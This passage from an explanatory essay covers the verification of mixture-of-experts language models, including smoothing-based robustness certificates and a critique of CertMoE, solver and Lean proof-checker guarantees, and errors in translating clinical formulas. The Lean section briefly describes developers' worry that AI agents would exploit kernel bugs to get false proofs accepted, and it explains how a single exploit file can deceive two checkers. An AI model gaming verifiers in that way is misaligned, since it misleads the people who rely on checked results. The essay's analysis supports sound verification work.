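Neither expert ranks word C first, but their mixture does. The mixture can therefore violate a requirement that C never come first, even when every expert meets it. A requirement that C score below A is convex, so the mixture would meet it if every expert did, but expert 2 doesn't.

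A router that chooses only one expert does not average their outputs, so any property that all the experts' outputs share also holds for the model's output, whether or not the property is convex. Properties of the model's behavior over time can still fail. If the router keeps switching between the two controllers, the vehicle swerves left, then right, and may hit the obstacle.

### From one layer to the answer

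Even a sound bound on one layer's output puts little limit on what the model finally writes, because later layers may magnify small differences. If each of 24 layers could at most double a difference, the guaranteed limit after all of them would be about 17 million times the original difference. The true effect is usually far smaller, but proving a smaller limit requires a tighter argument. Routing makes this harder still, because the output can jump at ties between experts, and no multiplying factor covers those jumps.

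Even models much smaller than Kimi K3 have too many routes to test one at a time. A layer that chooses 8 of 64 experts, as in OLMoE, has about 4.4 billion possible sets of experts for each token, and 16 such layers have about 10<sup>154</sup> combinations. Gu and colleagues count only the highest-scoring expert in each layer. For a model with 16 experts in each of 24 layers, this still gives about 10<sup>29</sup> paths, far more than the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens in a large training run.

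Tokens use only a small fraction of these 10<sup>29</sup> paths, but that may still be too many to test. On about 7 million tokens, Gu and colleagues measured a routing entropy of 22.2 bits in an ordinary model, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 million paths. A sample of this size cannot show much more variety than that.

Developers could instead restrict the paths. After 5,000 of 400,000 training steps, the same researchers identified a model's most frequent paths and allowed only those for the rest of training. The model averaged 48.9% on eight tests with 500 paths, 48.7% without the restriction, and 46.2% with 10 paths. Verifying each of the 500 paths separately would not be enough, because each token in a text takes its own path and the attention components mix information between tokens. A text of 20 tokens could combine 500 paths in about 10<sup>54</sup> ways, so a useful proof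 has to cover many combinations at once.

### A small mixture that a solver can check

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) presents a mixture of experts designed for verification. Its experts are decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the speed above 2?". Its router compares linear scores, as in a language model. In the version meant for verification, only the highest-scoring expert makes the decision.

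This design translates easily into logic. A decision tree is already a set of if-then rules. The router uses a softmax, whose exponentials are difficult for solvers, but the expert with the highest softmax weight always has the highest linear score. The researchers could therefore drop the exponentials without changing any decision, and they gave the resulting formula to a solver called Z3.

They trained their mixtures to imitate neural networks that had learned five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, playing Pong, swinging up a two-part pendulum, driving out of a valley and landing a spacecraft. They verified only the pole-balancing policies, checking that the pole would stay within a fixed angle of upright for 10 steps from every starting position in a given set. Z3 searched for a starting position that would violate this and found none for any of the policies tested.

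The proof covers the policy together with a linear approximation of the true equations of motion. It covers only a small part of the game, which lasts up to 200 steps. Verification on a laptop processor took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts generally affected the time more than the depth of the trees did.

One of Vasic and colleagues' best pole-balancing policies had two experts, one that always pushed the cart left and one that always pushed it right. Either expert alone would soon topple the pole. The router kept the pole up by choosing between them, using a single inequality in the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Only the whole system could balance the pole, so the proof had to include the router, the experts and the physics in one formula instead of treating each expert separately.

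Routing also made some policies simpler to describe. In a small grid world where the best move depends on which side of a diagonal the player stands, two constant experts and one dividing line were enough for every grid size tested. An ordinary decision tree needed 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid, because its tests can only draw horizontal and vertical boundaries. The difficulty of proof therefore comes from the size of the experts and the complexity of what they compute, not from routing itself.

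### The size limit of exact methods

Vasic and colleagues concluded that translating neural networks directly into such formulas doesn't scale to networks of any reasonable size. Specialised verifiers have since handled much larger networks, but the largest in the 2026 verification contest had 138 million weights. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small language model by current standards, has 14.3 billion. It uses 2.7 billion for each token, so even following a single route would mean handling a network about 20 times as large as the contest's largest.

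Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, compare three families of exact or bound-based verifiers, with examples from 2022 to 2025. They say none of the three applies to large language models or to networks whose route depends on the input. Part of the reason is that bounds loosen as they pass through the layers. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, point out that this looseness already makes one common method, interval bounds, hard to scale to BERT, a language model from 2018.

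### Guarantees from voting

Researchers who want guarantees for large models therefore often use randomised smoothing, which needs no access to the model's inner workings. It produces a robustness certificate, a guarantee that the output stays the same for every input within a given distance of the original. The guarantee usually holds only with a stated probability. Unlike the certificates for sorted lists, a robustness certificate does not show that the answer is correct.

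*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed the version relevant here, for images, and Zeng and colleagues adapted it to text as RanMASK. To classify a text of n words, RanMASK makes many copies, each of which keeps s randomly chosen words and replaces the rest with blanks. The model labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the text's classification.

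Now suppose an attacker changes d words. If a copy happens to blank out all of them, it is identical to a copy of the original text, so the model gives it the same label. Only copies that keep at least one changed word can switch their vote. The fraction of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a label has a share p of the votes on the original text, it keeps at least p − Δ after the attack. The vote is therefore safe whenever p − Δ is greater than ½. The software can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate, and this is why the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

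For a 20-word text with one changed word, Δ is simply the fraction of words kept:

- Keeping 16 words gives Δ = 0.8. Even a unanimous vote leaves a guaranteed share of only 0.2, so no certificate is possible.
- Keeping 10 words gives Δ = 0.5, which just rules out a certificate.
- Keeping 4 words gives Δ = 0.2, and a vote share above 0.7 is enough. For two changed words, the required share rises to about 0.87. For three, no certificate is possible.

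A worst-case guarantee against even one changed word therefore requires blanking out more than half the text. In one experiment on handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept only 45 of 784 pixels. Their classifier was still about 97% accurate, and for a typical image they could guarantee the label against any change to 8 pixels. *CR-UTP* (2024) states the same threshold for text attacks that succeed whenever the added word remains visible. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), the best masking rate for RanMASK on film reviews was 10% when an attacker could change up to 4% of the words, and 80% from 5% upwards. A typical review in that collection has about 19 words, and 4% of that is less than one word, so the attacker probably couldn't change any words until the allowance reached 5%.

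Heavy masking lowers accuracy because the model must classify the text from the words that remain. Zeng and colleagues describe a review whose only positive word is "love". If the software masks more than half the words, most copies lose that word and the vote may produce the wrong label. In their tests on film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 20% masking to 81.4% with 80%. At 90%, they could not train a working classifier.

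To get stronger certificates, Zeng and colleagues replaced Δ with βΔ, where β is the fraction of copies that still get the original label among those that keep a word the attacker will change. The replacement is sound because an attack can only remove votes from copies that had the original label. But β depends on which words the attacker picks, and Zeng and colleagues approximate it with the overall vote share p. Using β also cannot certify a text that has too little masking, because p − βΔ is the share of copies that get the original label and hide every changed word, which cannot exceed 1 − Δ.

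### CertMoE: certifying the route and then the label

Wang and colleagues argue that routing undermines this method. They say existing certificates depend on the model being one fixed function, but changing a word can send tokens to different experts, which changes the function. In two models, they found that more than half the tokens changed experts when the input changed. Attacks also broke over 30% of the certificates that existing methods issued for film reviews.

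Their remedy, CertMoE, first tries to certify the routing:

1. For each layer, it counts how many tokens in the text use each expert and lists the K most used, where K is the number of experts chosen per token.
2. It repeats this on randomly masked copies and ranks the experts by how often they make the list. The top Z experts, with Z larger than K, form the layer's pool.
3. It tries to certify that, for every text with up to d changed words, the top K experts in this ranking stay within the pool. The lowest score among the original top K must exceed the highest score outside the pool by more than 2βΔ.

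CertMoE then blocks all experts outside the pools. In the resulting sub-network, the router still computes its usual scores but can choose only from each pool. Another round of masking and voting certifies the label if the gap between the top two labels is greater than 2γΔ. The constants β and γ describe how often an expert or label ranks first when a copy keeps a changed word.

The final certificate covers the smallest number of changed words that any stage allows. Wang and colleagues limit the total risk of error with the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. They allow a 5% chance of error for all the routing certificates together and 5% for the label, so each final certificate should be wrong at most 10% of the time.

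The tests used three models on 100 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 100 news items, labelled by topic. All methods masked 20% of the words. Three standard attack programs then tried to change each certified label by altering no more words than the certificate allowed. The changes included near-synonyms and misspellings. The table compares RanMASK alone with RanMASK plus CertMoE. "Broken" is the percentage of certificates for which at least one attack succeeded.

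| Model and dataset | RanMASK: certified | RanMASK: broken | With CertMoE: certified | With CertMoE: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, reviews | 94% | 33.0% | 64% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, reviews | 89% | 39.3% | 44% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, reviews | 94% | 36.2% | 38% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, news | 89% | 10.1% | 78% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, news | 72% | 30.1% | 31% | 6.5% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, news | 89% | 7.9% | 27% | 0% |

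CertMoE filtered out most of the bad certificates and kept nearly all the good ones, at least for Qwen1.5-MoE on reviews. RanMASK issued 94 certificates, of which 31 failed and 63 survived. CertMoE issued 64, of which 4 failed and 60 survived. For Phi-3.5-MoE, more of the good certificates were lost, with survivors falling from 60 to 38.

Results were more mixed with SelfDenoise, a method in which a language model fills in the blanks before classification. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the violation rate on reviews fell from 39% to zero, but only 22 certificates remained, so the true rate could still be as high as 13%. For Qwen1.5-MoE on news, the rate fell only slightly, from 17.9% to 17.3%.

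The size of the pool mattered a lot. When Wang and colleagues required the top experts to stay exactly the same, CertMoE certified no reviews for Qwen1.5-MoE. The review results above for that model use a pool of 12 of its 60 experts, a fraction they chose using separate validation data. Adding CertMoE roughly doubles the running time of certification, but it does not slow down ordinary use because it runs only when someone requests a certificate.

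### Whether routing explains the broken certificates

The proof behind smoothing assumes only that the model gives the same output for identical masked texts, so it does not require a fixed route. *Text-CRS* (2023), another certification method for text, lists among smoothing's main advantages that it applies to any classifier. A model with a router is still a function from texts to labels, and switching between experts is part of how it computes that function. A correctly calculated certificate should therefore hold for it, as it would for any other model. If a third of the certificates fail, a calculation error is a more likely explanation than routing, and the masking rate suggests there was one.

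With 20% masking, a 20-word text keeps 16 words, so Δ for one changed word is 0.8. CertMoE's condition for the label requires the gap between two vote shares to exceed 2γΔ. That gap is at most 1, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 0.625. But γ has to be high when nearly all copies get the same label. If 95% of copies get the right label, at most 20 of those 95 percentage points can come from copies that hide the changed word. At least 75 must come from the 80% that keep it, so γ for that label is at least 75/80, or about 0.94. The condition then requires a gap of more than 1.5, while the actual gap with two labels is 0.9. An attacker might also choose a word that makes every copy containing it vote for the wrong label, so a worst-case guarantee has to set γ to 1.

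Wang and colleagues estimate β and γ from sampled votes, following Zeng and colleagues, rather than using a worst-case value. Masking 20% leaves Δ close to 0.8 for reviews of any normal length, so the stated condition should have ruled out almost every certificate in the table. The certificates must come either from estimates of γ that are too low or from a procedure that does not follow the condition.

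The RanMASK paper contains an example of such a departure. Its published procedure increases the number of changed words, d, until the condition fails, and then returns that d, which, read literally, is the first number of changes it could not certify. This would explain an otherwise impossible result in the paper. Zeng and colleagues report that, with 20% masking, more than half of the film reviews have a certificate for one changed word. But that masking rate leaves 15 words visible in a 19-word review, so the guaranteed vote share cannot exceed 4/19, or 0.21. The classifier was RoBERTa, which has no experts or router. If the baseline in the CertMoE study followed the same procedure, it would certify nearly every review that the model classified correctly, which would fit the high shares in the table.

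Wang and colleagues' test of pool sizes is also evidence against routing as the cause of the broken certificates. On reviews with Qwen1.5-MoE, the rate of broken certificates was 6.3% with a pool of 12 experts. With pools of 24, 36 and 48, it was 44.9%, 48.2% and 40.9%, all above the 33.0% for RanMASK alone. They attribute the higher rates to larger pools constraining the routing less. But the theorem's 10% limit applies to a pool of any size, because the voting stage is supposed to cover whatever choices the pool allows. As the pool approaches all 60 experts, containment becomes trivially true and the sub-network becomes the full model, so certificates that still fail there suggest a fault in the voting stage.

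They also tried masking 40% of the words and concluded that changing the masking rate alone does not solve the problem. But at 40%, Δ for one changed word is still about 0.6, so an informative test would mask well over half the words. Running the same methods on models without routing, which they did not do, would also help. If the routing explanation is right, those models' certificates should rarely fail.

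Selection is the most likely explanation for the drop in violations, since a text whose experts stay similar under masking probably also has a stable label. CertMoE may also allow fewer changed words, because it takes the minimum over all layers, but violations were also lower at each attack strength the researchers compared. One could test the selection explanation by keeping the same number of RanMASK certificates, chosen for the largest voting margins, and attacking those. If they held up as well as CertMoE's, the routing stage would add nothing.

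### Whether the pool contains every expert that runs

CertMoE's guarantee has a second gap that better constants would not close. The routing certificate concerns the experts that a text uses most, ranked over many masked copies of that text. But the sub-network matches the original model only if the pool contains every token's experts at every layer.

A layer of Qwen1.5-MoE chooses four experts per token. In a 20-token text, 19 tokens might use experts A, B, C and D, while the last uses W, X, Y and Z. A to D are then the four most used experts, and they will almost always remain so in masked copies of the text. W to Z may never be among the top four, so a pool of 12 can easily omit them even though containment holds perfectly. In the sub-network, the last token then has to use other experts, which changes its hidden state. If that token is the word "not", the label may change too.

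Wang and colleagues count over the whole text because certifying each token's route would be impractical, and they note that a change in one token's route may not affect the prediction. That is often true, but a proof cannot rely on it. To complete the proof, they would have to certify every token's experts or bound the effect of the tokens that leave the pool.

The last step of the argument also equates the sub-network's vote over masked copies of the text with the original model's answer. The two can differ even when no expert leaves the pool, because the original model processes the whole text once, without voting. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so it does not cover a user who receives the original model's answer.

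### A certificate that would hold

A developer can obtain a valid certificate for a model with routing without analyzing its experts. The developer masks more than half the words in each copy of the text, runs the complete model on every copy with its router unrestricted, and counts each result as a vote, assuming that the vote from any copy containing a changed word could switch. The original proof then applies. It still holds if a program fills in the blanks before classification, because that program counts as part of the classifier. The more recent *CluCERT* (2025) also replaces some words with similar ones before the vote, but it uses a different form of randomness and so needs its own calculation of how many votes can change.

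Routing could still invalidate the proof if the rest of the batch affects a text's route, because two identical masked copies might then get different labels. Running each copy alone would prevent this, as would using batch-invariant kernels in a model without capacity limits.

Such a certificate applies to the whole model, not to any particular expert. It guarantees only that a label will not change, even if that label is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest extending certification to longer answers by treating each new token as a classification. Under the union bound, the error probabilities would then add up, so a 10% chance of error per token would leave no guarantee after ten tokens. To keep the total risk for a 100-token answer at 10%, each token's certificate would need an error probability of 0.1%, and the model's prediction would have to win a vote over heavily masked text at every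 step.

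## What a calculator, solver or proof checker guarantees

Guarantees for a large model are hard to obtain because training determines what it computes, and nobody specified that computation beforehand. The argument from delegation avoids this problem by giving the difficult step to a program that people wrote for a task they could specify exactly. The argument's first premise is that the program's output is correct. The evidence for this is now very strong for some tools, but their guarantees are narrower than users may assume.

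### The chain from question to answer

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, describe delegation formally for a model that consults a logic solver. The chain has four steps:

| Step | Performed by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | Language model | The user's question | A logical formula |
| Decision | Solver | The formula | A verdict and a proof certificate |
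| Checking | Checker | Formula, verdict and certificate | Acceptance or rejection |
| Reporting | Language model | The verdict | The answer the user reads |

The solver and the checker are ordinary software. The model translates the question into a formula and reports the verdict, and its output can vary from run to run. Huang and Deng prove that if the formula is faithful to the question and the solver decides formulas correctly, the verdict gives the right answer. Their lemma does not establish that the translation is faithful or that the model reports the verdict correctly.

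Sometimes the model does the difficult work too. In Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the company Axiom Math says that its model, AxiomProver, translates a mathematical problem into the formal language Lean and looks for a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. The search may involve any amount of guesswork, because the checker examines only the finished proof.

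### Calculators and code interpreters

A calculator or code interpreter executes the instructions it receives. If a model writes a program that adds up the wrong column, even a perfect interpreter returns that column's sum.

The rounding that can change a router's choice of experts also affects calculators. Most software stores fractions in floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits. In Python, adding 1 to 10<sup>16</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>16</sup> gives 1 with whole numbers but 0 with floating-point numbers, because floating-point numbers of that size are 2 apart and the sum is rounded back to 10<sup>16</sup>. Both results follow Python's rules. A calculator's specification therefore has to include the number format and the rounding rule, and a calculator can meet that specification exactly and still return 0 when the true answer is 1.

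### Solvers and their certificates

A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. If one does, the formula is satisfiable. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or", and an assignment has to make every clause true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles subjects such as arithmetic. It can determine, for example, whether any numbers satisfy x > y, y > z and z > x.

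Suppose an engineer knows that at least one of two pumps, X and Y, is running and that X is off, and asks whether Y must be running. The model can turn this into a search for a counterexample, in which both facts hold but Y is off:

(x or y) and (not x) and (not y)

The solver returns "unsatisfiable". There is no counterexample, so Y must be running.

A satisfiable verdict is easy to check. Without the last clause, the formula has the satisfying assignment x = false, y = true. The first clause holds because y is true, and the second because x is false. A formula with 100 variables has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible assignments, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses.

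No single assignment can show that all of them fail, so an unsatisfiable verdict needs a different kind of certificate. For the pumps, one could simply try all four assignments. A refutation reaches the same conclusion by deduction:

1. "x or y" and "not x" together give "y".
2. "y" and "not y" together give the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

Both steps use a rule called resolution. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the rule removes that pair and joins whatever is left with "or". The checker only confirms that each step follows the rule and that the last line is empty. It does no searching, so it can be far simpler than the solver. However, refutations of some formulas are extremely long. For the three inequalities, the certificate can be their sum, x + y + z > x + y + z, which is impossible.

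A satisfiable verdict guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. On ordering puzzles, the system by Ramírez and Alvarez answers with whatever order its solver returns. If a puzzle states only that Ana finished before Ben and before Cleo, the solver may return Ana, Ben, Cleo. The system would then report that Ben came second, although Cleo could have. The solver has made no mistake, because its order meets every constraint. To establish that Ben came second, the system would have to add the constraint that he did not and get "unsatisfiable" from the solver.

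Leaving the reasoning to a solver works very well on suitable puzzles. Ramírez and Alvarez tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 generated puzzles. The system got 98.3% right with one call to the model, against 70.0% for a majority vote over five of the model's own answers. On 120 puzzles adapted from a public benchmark, the figures were 93.3% and 28.3%. A different small model did badly on one type of puzzle because it often mistranslated the constraints.

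### Checking an answer instead of trusting the program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker tests one answer at a time, without using any information about how the program works. It should accept the answer if the program is correct on all inputs and reject it if that answer is wrong, with a small probability of error in either case. The checker may also run the program on other inputs to test whether the results are consistent.

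Checking a result can take much less computation than producing it. For example, the school method takes a billion multiplications to find the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, with 1,000 rows and columns each. To check a proposed product C, Freivalds's method picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes at most 3 million multiplications. If C is wrong, the comparison exposes the error with a probability of at least one half. Twenty independent rounds therefore miss the error with a probability of less than one in a million, and they take at most 60 million multiplications.

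The certifying algorithms of McConnell and colleagues remove the element of chance by supplying evidence that each answer is correct. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. A certifying program returns either a seating plan or a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Such a ring makes the task impossible, because its guests would have to alternate between the tables, and an odd number cannot do so all the way around. The host can check either result without understanding the program.

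Like the checker for sorted lists, a checker for SAT refutations is small enough to prove correct. Tan, Heule and Myreen proved one, *cake_lpr* (2021), sound down to its machine code. The guarantee covers only the formula given to the checker, which may not express what the user meant to ask.

### Lean and its kernel

A proof assistant extends the same idea to most of mathematics. In Lean, the proof assistant most AI systems for mathematics use, people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a single language. Lean turns each proof into a complete record of its logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that record against the rules of Lean's logic. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search", including code from language models.

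A proof may also rely on axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof, or contain placeholders for missing steps, so users have Lean list everything a theorem depends on. In 2026 dozens of AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The company's technical account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, adds that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and no placeholders.

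Nobody can read 13 million lines to check that they prove the intended theorem, so a program called Comparator checks this. It takes a short file containing the statement and a long one containing the proof. According to Lean's documentation, it ensures that the long file proves exactly the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's checks. Users still have to trust the operating system, the hardware and the sandbox that isolates the proof's code.

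### How often the tools are wrong

Solvers are large programs that developers tune for speed, and some of their bugs, called soundness bugs, produce wrong verdicts. Winterer, Zhang and Su searched for these by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They took existing formulas, replaced operators with similar ones, such as "less than" with "at most", and compared the verdicts of two leading SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC4. When the verdicts differed, at least one had to be wrong. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports 819 confirmed bugs from a year of testing, including 184 soundness bugs.

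That count is not an error rate for ordinary use, since the inputs were unusual and the developers fixed most of the bugs. But people who depend on solvers also find such errors. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that the team found in CVC4's successor while testing its own verification software. The bug, a misplaced overflow check, could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

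The error can also come from outside the solver. A developer recalled on Hacker News that a compiler bug once made the SAT solver MiniSat return "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. Checking a certificate would have caught this, because a satisfiable formula has no valid proof of unsatisfiability.

Kernels are much smaller than solvers, and for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. Lean needed two emergency fixes within a week that July. One bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted.

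The other bug was more serious. It was in the kernel's handling of certain self-referring definitions, and it made it possible to prove any statement. Ramana Kumar used it to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeating a simple arithmetic rule. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that both Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted the disproof. A fix followed one hour after the formal report, according to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes the developers.

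Nanoda did not have this bug, but Lean's release note (2026) explains that Kumar's demonstration also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. A second checker therefore protects better against accidents than against deception. If two checkers each failed by chance on one proof in a thousand, independently, both would fail on about one in a million. But someone trying to deceive them can put an exploit for each into the same file.

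Developers worried that AI agents might exploit Lean when they could not find a genuine proof. By December 2026, Breitner had not seen an agent try this without explicit instructions. But Lean can also mislead people without any error in its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in a function that extracts part of a text.

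To guard against such tricks, users export the raw proof to a file that contains no runnable code and check it with separate programs. Lean's developers also encouraged others to write more checkers, and by December there were 36. Lean's public test suite includes 97 bad proofs that a checker should reject.

Breitner wanted a proof checker that was itself guaranteed to be right, and first tried a program that justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This would have certified each proof the program accepted without proving the program correct in general, but it was too slow. Breitner's later checker, con-leche, has a formal proof that, assuming set theory, it cannot accept a false theorem.

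On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with its model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The raw proof filled 62 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks as they finished. The proof checker Nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Each used dozens of processor threads.

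An older version of con-leche declined the proof because the checker did not support one of the definitions. Declining a proof is different from rejecting it, and a sound checker does not have to accept every true theorem. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

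### What people still have to read

A kernel checks that a proof is valid for a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement is the theorem they have in mind. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such proofs, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> ≠ c<sup>n</sup>. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false.

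People would discover this mistake, since no proof of a false statement should pass. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone requires a, b and c to be positive but also adds the condition a ≥ c. The left side is then always larger than the right, so the kernel would accept a valid proof, a few lines long, of a theorem that is not Fermat's.

There is much more to read for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which combining any two gives another in the collection and each one has an inverse. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that each of them belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof took up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

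Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that the kernel checked every logical step. Human referees therefore don't need to search those lines for gaps. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the new proof reaches by a different route.

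The kernel could not check whether the definitions describe the right groups. Most sporadic groups are missing from Mathlib, the library whose definitions experts have reviewed. The statement therefore relies on a separate AI-generated library, where the Xena Project counts about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic group definitions.

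| Theorem | Lines of Lean | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | One line of arithmetic |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | A two-line definition and the parts of Mathlib it uses |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib |

The Xena Project considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the classification's statement is right. If a faulty definition had left out a genuine simple group, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and no proof of it should exist. But this reasoning does not rule out definitions that also admit groups that do not belong. The list would still contain every simple group, and the theorem would be easier to prove.

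An independent proof that each definition gives the expected group would rule out such errors. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Proving that these groups match the ones in Axiom's statement would test much of the list. Eleven sporadic groups would remain, including the largest, the Monster.

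A correct formal statement may still be weaker than the claim that accompanies it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By the Xena Project's count, the code for about 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the conjecture itself.

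Experts can also disagree about whether a formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, addresses the existence part of a Millennium Prize problem. Five outside physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and were satisfied that it matched, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to understand the 1,147-page proof fully, and they did not have to, because a kernel can check it. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI proved. Running more checkers cannot resolve this dispute, because both sides can accept every line of the proof.

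## Whether the question is translated faithfully

Doctors use the Cockcroft-Gault formula to estimate how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance as (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women. A man of 60 who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL gets (80 × 72) / (72 × 1.0) = 80 mL/min. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre instead, which makes his level 88.4. If a model passes 88.4 to the calculator without converting it, the calculator returns 0.9 mL/min.

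The calculator is right both times, so the first premise of the argument from delegation holds, but the second fails because the model did not translate the question faithfully. A doctor would notice this error, since a clearance of 0.9 would mean that the kidneys had almost stopped working. Other errors give plausible results. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who weighs 61 kg. The paper's version of the formula uses an "ideal" weight calculated from her height and gives a clearance of about 41. A model that had to recall the formula from memory used her actual weight and got about 47. Doctors use such estimates to set drug doses, and they could not tell from the number 47 alone that the model had used a different weight.

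### Clinical calculations

The same researchers measured how much a model gains by handing the arithmetic to a program. They tested the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on 1,100 patient notes, 20 for each of 55 clinical calculators. In the main comparison, the model received the note, the formula and the correct value of every input. It either did the arithmetic itself or wrote a short Python program for an interpreter to run. In a harder version, it had to write the program from only the note and the question.

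| What the model received | What did the arithmetic | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, formula and correct inputs | The model | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| Note, formula and correct inputs | A program | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Note only | A program | 28.0% | 44.7% |

The smaller model gained 3.3 points (95% interval −3.5 to 10.4), which could easily be chance. The larger one gained 7.1 points (interval 0.5 to 14.6). Both gains are much smaller than the loss of more than 45 points when the model had to supply the formula and inputs itself.

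Even with everything supplied, the remaining errors were mostly translation errors. One annotator read 60 wrong answers from each model, all from programs that had run normally. In 46 of the smaller model's and 32 of the larger model's, the program used the wrong variables or units, sometimes by converting values that were already in the right unit. Most of the other programs took a wrong branch, for example by choosing the neighbouring band in a scoring table.

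The harder version withheld both the formula and the inputs, so it cannot show which mattered more. In another test, the researchers wrote the functions for 22 of the calculators by hand, and the models only had to find the listed inputs in the note. Both models got about 97% of those 440 cases right, compared with 40% and 58% when they wrote their own programs from the note alone. This suggests that finding a named value in a note is easier than knowing which formula and values to use. However, the 22 calculators include no point-based scores, for which reading the note takes more judgement.

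The formula may also be wrong. The researchers checked all 55 against the medical literature and questioned 16. Current guidelines have replaced four of these, including a kidney formula that adjusts for race. Cockcroft-Gault is among the 16 because experts disagree on which weight to use. A program can implement any of these 16 correctly and still give an answer that a specialist would reject. The descriptions of the formulas that the researchers gave the models were also wrong or incomplete in 28 of the 55 cases, and the researchers reran the tests after correcting them.

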